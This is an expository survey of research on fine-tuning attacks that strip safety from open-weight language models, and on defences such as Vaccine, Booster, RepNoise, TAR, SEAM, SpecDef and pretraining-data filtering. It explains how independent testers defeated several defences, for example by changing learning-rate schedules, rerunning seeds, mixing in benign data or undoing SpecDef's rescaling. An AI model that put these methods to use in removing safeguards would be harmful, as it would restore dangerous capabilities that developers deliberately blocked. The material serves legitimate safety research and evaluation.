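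They measure safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal safe answers. When training moves the weights by a small amount Δθ, the resulting loss of safety is about

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's predictions react to small changes in its weights. If F has large values in only a few directions, only movement in those directions does much damage.

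Now let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, which records how the gradient changes as the weights move. After training for a time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t g + (t²/2) H g

Suppose g has no component along the safety-relevant directions. The first term is then harmless, but H g may still have a component along them. If it does, the displacement in those directions grows as t². The loss of safety grows as the square of that displacement, so it grows as t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

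A model with two weights, a and s, shows how fine-tuning can erode safety even when it has no effect on safety at first. Suppose safety depends only on s, both weights start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −a + 0.1as. The slope in the s direction is 0.1a, which is zero at the start, so training initially moves only a. As a grows, so does the slope, and training pushes s down. At time t = 1, s is about −0.05, and at t = 2 it is about −0.2. If the safety loss is 50s², it rises from about 0.125 to 2 between those times.

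The proof depends on several conditions:

- Before fine-tuning, the model already gives safe answers their ideal probabilities. (A weaker version of this condition is enough.)
- Nearly all of the safety loss comes from movement in a small number of directions.
- The fine-tuning gradient starts out nearly orthogonal to those directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them with at least some minimum strength.
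- The losses are smooth, training follows the gradient continuously, and not much time has passed.

Springer and colleagues call the decline of safety inevitable under these conditions, but the conditions already include the bending. Whether the bending happens in a real model, and how strongly, has to be measured. The quartic law explains damage by harmless data. It doesn't apply to openly harmful data, where the gradient points into the sensitive directions from the start, so the displacement grows as t and the loss as t².

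Their experiments support only part of the theory. They estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions do dominate. They also trained two small models on seven datasets and calculated how much of the resulting weight change lay in the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, this overlap was higher for harmful data and for bad medical and financial advice than for ordinary data. But it did not distinguish a set of harmless examples chosen for their similarity to harmful ones, even though training on these examples raised one model's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a 1-to-5 scale. With LoRA, overlap and harm had no clear relation.

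The researchers didn't track how the damage grew over time, so the fourth-power growth remains untested. They also didn't measure the strength of the bending, which would take too much computation. Safety didn't always decline. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with LoRA on either dialogue summaries or school mathematics left its harmfulness score at 1.10, compared with 1.11 before.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on a related assumption, that safety has its own directions in the weights. They identified the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most in five Llama and Qwen models. Keeping only the part of a later training update that lay in these directions preserved the update's effect better than keeping an equally large random part, whether the update taught mathematics or harmful answers. When they trained on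 a mixture of the two and removed these directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together.

This doesn't refute Springer and colleagues' theory, which requires safety to be sensitive to certain directions but allows those directions to affect other things too. The two teams also identified their directions in different ways. But if the same directions matter for both mathematics and safety, training on mathematics could move the model along them from the first step. Much of the damage from harmless data might then occur without any bending.

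### Recognition without refusal

A model could also stop refusing harmful requests while still recognising them as harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment connects a model's existing recognition of harm to refusal, and that fine-tuning on harmless data disturbs this connection. They trained models on 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca and measured attack success on harmful requests. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as released and after two amounts of extra safety training.

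| Version | Attack success, before | Attack success, all weights trained | Attack success, LoRA | MMLU, before | MMLU, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| With 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 63.1% | 47.2% |

Training all the weights lowered the Llama models' MMLU scores by a fifth to a quarter, so it damaged their general abilities as well as their refusals. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct isolates the loss of refusal better, because its attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6% while its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. The gap between LoRA and full training may also explain some of the disagreement about how dangerous it is to fine-tune on harmless data.

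Guo and colleagues traced the change by converting the internal state after each layer into token scores, then comparing the highest-scoring refusal token with the highest-scoring compliant one. In the aligned Llama model, the refusal score rose above the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but it was outweighed by the compliance score, which rose earlier and went higher.

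They then copied internal states from the aligned model into the damaged one. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of refusal's lead, and they conclude that this layer controls the switch. The figure is weak evidence for that conclusion, because after the final layer a model only rescales the state and turns it into token scores. Copying that state therefore nearly copies the answer, wherever the damage lies. The smaller effect of copying at earlier layers is more informative, because it suggests that the damaged model's late layers override a healthy signal.

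Refusal was also easy to restore. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0%, and after training on 5,000, 50 were enough. Ten examples could hardly teach a model to recognise harm from scratch. The failed repair by Liu and colleagues differed because it followed deliberate damage and used reinforcement learning. The repairs by Guo and colleagues mostly preserved exam scores, but these scores would not show whether the model had begun to refuse too much.

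Starting the damaged model's answer with an apology also cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with the most safety training. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's knowledge of what is harmful had survived. This is weak evidence, because Qi and colleagues got much the same result from base models with no safety training.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides better support, identifying one direction in a model's internal state for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing the state along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful. Pushing it along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing whether the model judges the instruction harmful. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had minimal effect on their internal judgement of harm, so the separation between judging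 harm and refusing seems to hold for deliberate attacks as well as for harmless data.

Guo and colleagues also report results that bear on a rival explanation, that a few examples do the damage because their gradients conflict with safety. They ranked the Alpaca examples with He, Xia and Henderson's gradient method and trained the released Llama model on the 100 that least resembled harmful data. Attack success still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. A second ranking method gave 66.7%. Conflicting examples are therefore not necessary for the damage, but they can make it considerably worse. For the version with 256 safety examples, avoiding conflicting examples cut attack success from 83.0% to 54.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that all selections do comparable harm.

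Results from larger datasets are weaker evidence about refusal. Training the released Llama model on 5,000 harmless examples with LoRA raised attack success to 44.8%, so LoRA was no longer protecting it well. Training all the weights raised attack success to 71.2%, but the model then scored only 28.0% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It had lost much more than the connection between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it.

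Researchers also disagree about where the connection breaks. Guo and colleagues place the critical change in the final layer, whereas *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the internal structure of refusal is damaged most in the middle-to-late layers of the same Llama model. Both could be right because they measured different things, but a developer who protected only the final layer would be relying on Guo and colleagues' result alone.

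## How do developers try to build resistance into the weights?

Harmful fine-tuning mostly restores access to knowledge that safety training left in the model. A developer who plans to publish the weights can make that knowledge hard to recover through further training, as most published defences try to do, or keep it out of the model from the start.

### The defender's problem

The developer has to keep the model safe without seeing the data that somebody else will later train it on. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) require the model to stay safe whether a small or large share of that data is harmful, within a set range, and without the developer knowing the share in advance.

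With open weights, the attacker also chooses the training method. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) treat each attack as a function that turns the released weights θ into new weights attack(θ). They want the model to stay safe after a broad range of strong attacks. They exclude attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the model's original training cost, since those attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

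A useful defence has to resist attacks while leaving ordinary use intact, and preferably ordinary fine-tuning as well. Overwriting the weights with noise, for example, would stop attackers but also make the model useless to everyone else. Fine-tuning is harder to preserve than ordinary use, because an attack is the same kind of training on different data.

### Vaccine, Booster and a hybrid

Researchers designed Vaccine and Booster for fine-tuning services. Both change the developer's own safety training and leave the customer's training alone.

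In *Vaccine*, Huang and colleagues blame the loss of safety on embedding drift. A model's embeddings, in this sense, are the internal states it computes in each layer, and training on harmful data shifts the states that the model computes for its safety examples. Vaccine trains the model to refuse even when its states have shifted. For a safety example x with loss L, and for the state h_l of layer l, the trainer computes

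g_l = ∇_{h_l} L(x; θ)

δ_l = ρ g_l / ‖g_l‖

The vector δ_l is the shift of length ρ that raises the safety loss fastest. The trainer then runs the example through the model again with h_l + δ_l in place of h_l, and takes an ordinary gradient step on the resulting loss. For small ρ, the loss with one layer shifted is about L + ρ‖g_l‖, so Vaccine in effect penalises a model whose refusals are sensitive to small changes in its internal states. Storing a shift for every layer takes a lot of memory, so *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) shifts only some layers.

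Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data containing different proportions of harmful examples, then plotted the models' internal states. When the proportion was high, the states drifted in one direction both with and without Vaccine, but less with it. The plot is only suggestive because it was made with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and distorts distances.

Booster works on the weights instead of the internal states. At each step of safety training, the developer simulates a small harmful step and makes it less effective:

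g_h = ∇L_h(θ)

θ̃ = θ − ε g_h / ‖g_h‖

g̃_h = ∇L_h(θ̃)

Here L_h is the loss on a batch of harmful answers and ε is the length of the simulated step. The developer restores the original weights and updates them with

g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h)

where g_s is the usual safety gradient and λ sets the strength of the defence. The simulated step lowers the harmful loss by about ε‖g_h‖, and for small ε the difference g_h − g̃_h is the gradient of that reduction. Descending along it therefore shortens the harmful gradient. If the gradient has length 3 and ε is 0.1, the simulated step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.3. If Booster cuts the length to 1, the same step lowers it by about 0.1.

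Booster simulates only one short step of harmful fine-tuning, so it flattens the loss on harmful data only near the released weights. A long attack soon leaves that region. An attacker who has the weights can also compensate for smaller gradients by raising the learning rate, which a customer of a fine-tuning service may not be able to do.

Akram and colleagues combined Vaccine and Booster in one update by computing g_s with Vaccine's shifted states and adding Booster's term. Each step takes about four forward and backward passes instead of one. They aligned Llama-2-7B separately with Vaccine, Booster and the hybrid, then fine-tuned each model on 500 harmful examples. Before the attack, all three models refused all ten test prompts. Afterwards, the Booster model refused five, the Vaccine model three and the hybrid two. But the hybrid did best on OpenAI's moderation score, where lower is safer,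 with 0.315 against 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine.

These differences are too small to support a ranking. When Akram and colleagues repeated the hybrid run with identical settings, the model refused four prompts instead of two. They also tested no undefended model, so the experiment doesn't show how much any of the methods helped. Increasing ρ from 0.5 to 4 lowered the moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221 without increasing the number of refusals, which is the clearest pattern in their results. They suggest that the Vaccine component mainly affects what the model writes and the Booster component mainly affects whether it refuses, but only the claim about Vaccine has much support.

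### Turning harmful answers into noise

RepNoise trains a model so that its internal states for harmful answers resemble random noise, and also raises the model's loss on those answers. If two harmful answers produce states that look like the same noise, the later layers can't predict which words should follow, and the gradient from a harmful example gives the attacker little information about how to change the weights.

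Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, looked for this effect in the gradients. They computed gradients on 100 harmful and 100 harmless batches and plotted two of the main directions in which the gradients varied. In the RepNoise model, the harmful gradients were scattered at random but still overlapped with the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gradient accumulated over many harmful batches remains usable, which would explain why RepNoise is weaker against attacks with more data or larger steps.

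This is plausible because averaging gradients over many batches reduces their noise. Suppose each batch's gradient consists of a useful part of length 1, the same for every batch, and a random part of length 10. One batch is almost useless to the attacker, but averaging 400 batches shrinks the random part to about 10/√400 = 0.5, half the length of the useful part. To stop a patient attacker, the defence would have to remove the useful part entirely. The plots cover only a few groups of weights, so they don't establish how much of the useful part RepNoise leaves.

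### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues' own method, TAR (short for tampering attack resistance), simulates whole attacks instead of a single step and judges the model by its state afterwards. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard and then solves

min_θ λ_TR E_attack[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain L_retain(θ)

E_attack is the average over a set of simulated attacks. The tamper-resistance loss L_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe. To protect refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues use the DPO loss for L_TR, with the refusal as the preferred answer. The retain loss L_retain combines the usual next-token loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's internal states on that text. The two λ coefficients set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

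The objective is nested because attack(θ) is itself the result of a training run. In the simplest case the attack is a single step, θ′ = θ − η∇L_h(θ). By the chain rule, the gradient that the developer needs is

(I − ηH) ∇L_TR(θ′)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the harmful loss. The simulated attacks in TAR have 64 steps, so the exact gradient would contain a product of 64 such matrices, each with as many rows and columns as the model has weights. Tamirisa and colleagues leave the matrices out. They compute ∇L_TR at the attacked weights and apply it directly to the original ones, as if any change to the starting weights carried through the attack unaltered. This approximation is worst for attacks that move the weights a long way.

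Even with this approximation, TAR takes a lot of computation. To restrict hazardous knowledge, the team ran 750 rounds of training. With one 64-step attack per round, that adds roughly 48,000 simulated steps to the 750 real ones. The count is rough because the team also used a shortcut for sampling attacks. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left TAR out of their comparisons in *Deep Ignorance* because they considered it computationally demanding and delicate.

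The choice of L_TR also matters. An obvious choice is to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss exploded during the first few steps of each simulated attack and then came back down, so the attack was only delayed. For hazardous knowledge they got better results by maximising entropy, so that the attacked model stays uncertain about every next word of a hazardous text. Simulated attacks then made little progress at any stage. (Token Buncher, the defence against reinforcement learning, lowers entropy instead.)

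The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The knowledge questions come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Random guessing would score 25%. The post-attack figures are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. RMU is an earlier method that, like RepNoise, makes the model's internal states on hazardous text resemble noise. The last two columns give accuracy on unrelated subjects in MMLU.

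| Field | No defence | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other subjects, no defence | Other subjects, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

By this measure, TAR kept most of the hazardous knowledge inaccessible, while RMU's protection almost disappeared. But TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 points on average. A developer who had spent heavily to gain ten points on MMLU would probably not accept that loss for a safeguard.

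The benefit was much smaller for refusals than for knowledge. After five fine-tuning attacks, the ordinary Llama model answered an average of 72.5% of harmful test requests and the TAR model 63.9%. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The team ran only 100 rounds of training for refusals, which may explain part of the difference.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested their method more thoroughly than most, and they added new attacks when they found ones that broke earlier versions. Protection still varied against LoRA and other methods that train few parameters, and against some learning rates that the simulated attacks had not covered. Attackers can choose from many training methods, so a defence that depends on real attacks resembling the simulated ones leaves a gap. The team expects developers can patch such gaps one at a time.

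### Making harmful training destroy the model

Wang and colleagues' SEAM defence lets the attacker train the model but makes that training ruin it. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) write both TAR and SEAM as a defence loss plus a loss that preserves usefulness. TAR's defence loss depends on the model after an attack, whereas SEAM's depends on the gradients at the released weights.

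Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on benign ones. SEAM minimises

L = L_ul + α L_up + β L_sd

L_sd = g_a · g_b / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

The self-destructive loss L_sd is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and it reaches its minimum of −1 when they point in opposite directions. The unlearning loss L_ul pushes the model away from the harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage with them. The utility loss L_up trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Without it, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing.

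When an attacker takes a step of length η along the harmful gradient, the benign loss changes by approximately

−η g_a · g_b

Suppose the gradients of the harmful loss and the benign loss both have length 1, and their cosine is −1. A step of 0.1 that lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 then raises the benign loss by about the same amount. If the gradients kept their lengths and directions for ten steps, the benign loss would rise by about 1, and the probability of each correct token in a benign answer would fall to about 37% of its former value, on average.

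Training the gradients apart requires the gradient of L_sd, which involves second derivatives. For a model with seven billion weights, the full matrix of second derivatives would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Wang and colleagues avoid computing this matrix by moving the weights a tiny distance and measuring how much each gradient changes.

They then attacked Llama-2-7B with 1,000 harmful examples at several learning rates. The harm score is a classifier's average rating of the model's answers to harmful requests. General ability is the average score on four standard tests, where guessing gets roughly 25%.

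| Attack | Harm score, no defence | Harm score, SEAM | Ability, no defence | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 | 51.6% | 50.8% |
| Lowest learning rate | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| Second lowest | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| Highest | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2% | 26.6% |

After the strongest attacks, the model answered with strings of commas and common words. Ordinary fine-tuning still worked. After training on film reviews, the protected model classified 94.4% correctly, against 94.0% for the original, and on school mathematics it scored 17.3% against 18.8%. When Wang and colleagues left out L_sd, the loss term that makes the gradients oppose each other, attacks no longer damaged general ability, so the opposed gradients seem to cause the collapse.

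They also tried to repair a collapsed model with 10,000 benign or harmful examples, but its ability stayed near 25%. An attacker who had kept a copy of the download would lose only one training run and could start again with different settings.

One setting to change is the data, because an attacker can add benign examples to repair the damage as it happens. If a fraction p of the data is harmful and the gradients are exactly opposite with length 1, the combined gradient is

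(1 − p) g_b + p g_a = (1 − 2p) g_b

At p = 0.5 the update is zero and the model doesn't change. No mixture lowers both losses, because a smaller share of harmful data makes the model better at benign tasks and worse at harmful ones, and a larger share does the reverse.

Exact opposition is a special case, however. If the attacker trains on an equal mixture of harmful and benign data, and the two gradients have unit length and cosine c, a step of size η lowers each loss by about η(1 + c)/2. When c is −0.9, a step of 0.1 lowers both losses by 0.005. The attack is then 20 times slower than one on harmful data alone, but it does not damage the model. SEAM also opposes the gradients only at the released weights and only for the developer's own examples, so the opposition may weaken as the weights move or when the attacker picks different benign data.

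Wang and colleagues tested two attacks of this kind. In one, they fine-tuned on benign data with up to 20% harmful examples. At 20%, the protected model had a harm score of 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model, and kept its general ability. In the other, they added a benign loss to the harmful one with a weight of up to 0.2. As the weight increased, the protected model's harm score rose from 3.1 to 9.4 and its general ability rose slightly, from 42.7% to 44.6%.

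SEAM held up well in both tests, but each ended with the harm score just below 10, near the highest value it reached. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised when its harm score is above 10 and its ability is above 30%. They don't report what happens with more harmful data or a larger benign weight.

An attack on a model protected by SEAM can fall between the two outcomes the defence aims for, a model that refuses and a model that is useless. Of ten attacks on protected Llama 3 models, one left the 8-billion-weight model with a harm score of 12.6 and an ability of 35.5%, and another left the 3-billion-weight model with 17.5 and 40.4%. When the researchers built the defence from half of the harm categories and attacked with the other half, the weakest attack produced a harm score of 11.7 with almost no loss of ability. All these harm scores are far below the 75 to 80 that strong attacks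 reach on undefended models.

### The limits of slowing an attack down

A developer might accept that an attack will eventually succeed and try to make it take too long. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, study how far this can go. (Rosati also led the work on RepNoise.) For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss and the best possible method that uses only gradients, the number of steps that guarantees a loss within ε of the minimum is about

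√(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε)

Here θ₀ is the starting point, θ* is the minimum and L now stands for the smoothness constant, which limits how quickly the gradient can change. When L is large, long steps overshoot and training breaks down, so the attacker has to take short steps. If L is 100 times larger, the attacker needs ten times as many steps.

A developer can raise L, the maximum curvature of the loss, without changing what the model writes. Consider a toy model with two weights, a and b, whose output is ab and whose loss is ½(ab − y)², where y is the target output. The curvature of the loss with respect to b is its second derivative, a². If a = 1 and b = 2, the output is 2 and the curvature is 1. If a = 1,000 and b = 0.002, the output is still 2, but the curvature is a million, so the largest stable learning rate for b is a million times smaller.

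SpecDef, a defence built by Rosati and colleagues, multiplies the largest singular values of a few of a model's weight matrices. These values measure how strongly a matrix can stretch its input. SpecDef also adds layers that cancel the effect on the output, and the model's scores on standard tests changed by about a point at most. With a large enough multiplier, fine-tuning with standard methods made the model break down at every learning rate they tried. Three optimisers that take curvature into account did not overcome the defence either.

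SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so it fails one of the defender's basic requirements. Rosati and colleagues also prove that a knowledgeable attacker can undo it, and that the work required grows only linearly with the size of the model. If M is the largest singular value in the protected model, an attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by training a model about k times as large. With M = 1,000,000 and k = 3, it drops to 100.

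This trade-off favours the attacker. If the developer squares M, the attacker can get back to the same value by doubling k. On a small model with 360 million weights, Rosati and colleagues undid a multiplier of ten million. Undoing it raised training memory from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which would deter only an attacker with very little computing power.

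Rosati and colleagues conclude that no defence that works by slowing down harmful training can guarantee security. Their proof covers only defences that raise the curvature by rewriting the weights, in networks whose inputs and other components stay within certain bounds. A developer might instead try to increase the distance ‖θ₀ − θ*‖, which also appears in the formula for the number of steps, or to trap the attacker in a poor local minimum. The proof doesn't rule out either option, but Rosati and colleagues reject both because earlier research found that fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance and that bad minima are rare and hard to construct.

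The theorem therefore does not cover SEAM to the extent that SEAM damages the model instead of delaying the attacker. It also does not cover removing knowledge from the training data, because the attacker then has to supply the missing information as well as computation.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dangerous biology from the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens and compared filtered with unfiltered data. A search flagged each document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The stricter filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the main collection and 9.36% of a smaller one used in the last stage of training. A milder version sent the flagged documents in the smaller collection to a trained classifier and deleted only 4.96% of that collection.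 Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but much worse on biological questions from WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats. They reported that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal states on harmful text but leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights.

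On the original WMDP biology test, a program that always picks the longest answer scores 46%, so an attack can raise the score by teaching a model to guess better. To guard against this, they used only questions that three other models could not answer from the choices alone. They also had the tested models judge each possible answer without seeing the others.

Filtering looks weaker in the experiments by Rosati and colleagues. They fine-tuned the strictly filtered model on biology, and at their highest learning rate it passed 60% on WMDP after about 126 steps. That is about twice as long as TAR lasted, but far short of 10,000 steps. At a lower learning rate, the filtered model was still at 48% after 510 steps. These results suggest that the amount of resistance depends heavily on the attack. They don't refute the claim by O'Brien and colleagues, because the two teams used different training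 settings and scored answers differently.

O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. The researchers expect good data to be the main obstacle for attackers. Creating the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000, and those are a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material, which would take rarer expertise to put together. Nobody has measured how much of that material an attacker would need.

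Filtering training data can remove only what a model has to learn from particular documents, such as how to culture a virus. The ability to write a threatening letter and the willingness to help with a harmful request don't depend on a small set of texts, so filtering can't remove them. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data without toxic and other harmful text, and these models were not consistently harder to attack by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. Filtering therefore can't replace refusal training, and it offers little protection when a model stops refusing requests on subjects that take no special knowledge.

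The models in the main experiment were also small and weak by current standards and had no chat training. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which shows little about whether a stronger model could infer the missing facts from its remaining knowledge of biology.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract, but adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, so the two defences complement each other. When the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, no defence or combination of defences worked.

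This matters less when the information comes from a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could find and read the same passage, so the model adds little. The model would add more if it could combine many passages or explain them to someone who could not understand them alone. Questions about a single abstract do not test either ability.

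## Do models hold up when independent researchers attack them?

The people who design a defence usually test it first, against attacks they choose themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares these results with those of outside testers. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while in outside tests the best defences lasted for only several hundred training steps. This comparison alone doesn't prove much of a gap, because a step normally uses a batch of examples, and 300 steps with 32 examples each use 9,600 examples. Better evidence comes from researchers who took a published defence and repeated its own tests.

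### Repeating the original tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked two defences, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the protected models that each defence's creators had released, checked their code with those creators, and mostly kept to the kinds of attack that the creators had said their defences could resist. RepNoise's creators had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's creators had reported that their defence resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

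The original RepNoise test involved no randomness, because the training examples always came in the same order and the model always wrote its most probable token. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

TAR gave a similar result. Its creators had tried three of the attacks once each on hazardous biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. Two had failed completely and the third had reached about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each passed 60%, close to the 71% that the model scored before TAR. Zhang also found that the same attack on TAR could succeed from one random starting point and fail from another, in a 2025 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,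 *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

If three attacks each work in one run out of five, a researcher who tries each attack once will see all three fail about half the time. An attacker can repeat any of them and keep the best result.

The results also depended on the training software. The original RepNoise tests used a custom program that computed the loss on the question and on padding (the filler that brings short examples up to a common length) as well as on the harmful answer, so each attack partly trained the model to predict filler. When Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used program and computed the loss on the answers alone, the attack worked more consistently, and the protected model became as harmful as the unprotected one. They also found that 75.3% of the original test examples had appeared in the data used to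 build the defence and to attack it, so the test gave little evidence of how the model would respond to new questions.

Researchers overcame TAR by changing only the attack's learning rate schedule, which took no extra computation. Much of TAR's protection seems to come from very large gradients in the first few steps of an attack, which change the weights so much that the model stops working. An attack that kept early training stable avoided this and reliably recovered most of the hazardous knowledge.

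Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found that LoRA largely defeated TAR in biology. But the main result in the version that Qi and colleagues examined was an average over 28 attacks. Only two of these used LoRA, while 20 were variations on ordinary fine-tuning with a single dataset. If 26 attacks left a model at 28% accuracy and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 30.6%, barely above guessing, even though an attacker could reach 65% by using either of those two.

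### Knowledge that was still there

Changing the format of the test questions could alter the result even without an attack. The standard test gives the model each question as plain text and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. The first released version of TAR scored 24.0% on hazardous biology this way. When Qi and colleagues added Llama 3's usual beginning-of-text marker, accuracy rose to 39.8%. When they used the model's normal chat format and read its answer from the full response, accuracy was above 45%. The model had kept much of its hazardous knowledge, which the standard test missed.

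TAR's creators then removed biology texts mistakenly included in the data meant to preserve ordinary knowledge, and released a second version. Its accuracy stayed between 24% and 28% in every format, but it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is. The table shows its other side effects. For each figure, Qi and colleagues tried the prompt with and without the opening marker and kept the result more favourable to the model.

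| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered with the worst grade | 4.3% | 18.8% |

A developer who checked only MMLU would see an 11-point drop and miss the near-total loss of ability in school mathematics. Training the model to lose one kind of hazardous knowledge also made it more willing to answer other harmful requests, as the last row shows.

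TAR and RepNoise are both supposed to remove harmful information from the weights. If they did, training on data that lacks this information could not bring it back. Qi and colleagues trained the TAR model on texts whose content its creators had wanted it to retain, and it recovered most of its accuracy on hazardous biology. Training the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. So both models must have kept the information in some form. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did better on a similar test, in which training on ordinary encyclopedia text restored none of the missing knowledge.

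Qi and colleagues conclude that the creators of such defences should claim less, not that the defences are worthless. They point to the ratings for burglary-resistant safes, where TL-15 means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers who know this won't expect it to withstand a much longer attack. A comparable claim for a language model would specify the training methods, the data and the number of steps, and would give the worst result over several random seeds. The tests should also include attacks designed against that particular defence.

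Many developers of open-weight models have not published harmful fine-tuning experiments. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such experiments before releasing the weights.

### A search for the worst case

Qi and colleagues examined two defences closely. For *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues tested many more models, using the same procedure on each. They attacked 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights in nine ways. Two of the attacks train on harmless text, one with LoRA and one on all the weights. Two more do the same with harmful data, and another uses harmful data in French. Three are types of jailbreak-tuning, a family of fine-tuning attacks. The ninth, the embedding attack, uses gradients to adjust the model's internal representation of a prompt without changing the weights.

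For every pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings, using the earlier results to choose the later ones. The total was 6,720 attacks. From each set of 40, the researchers kept the attack with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth.

Searching over attack settings addresses the weakness that Qi and colleagues exposed. With one fixed group of settings, a model can look resistant because those settings work poorly on it, and a comparison between two models may reflect luck in the choice of settings. The limit on lost ability rules out attacks that raise the harm score by ruining the model. When Hossain and colleagues raised the permitted loss from a tenth to a fifth, harm scores rose again, most noticeably for the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights.

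All 21 models failed, each scoring above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one attack that stayed within the limit on lost ability. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90 in the worst case. One of these, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had scored 0.64 before any attack, so its 0.90 reflects weak safety training as much as the attack.

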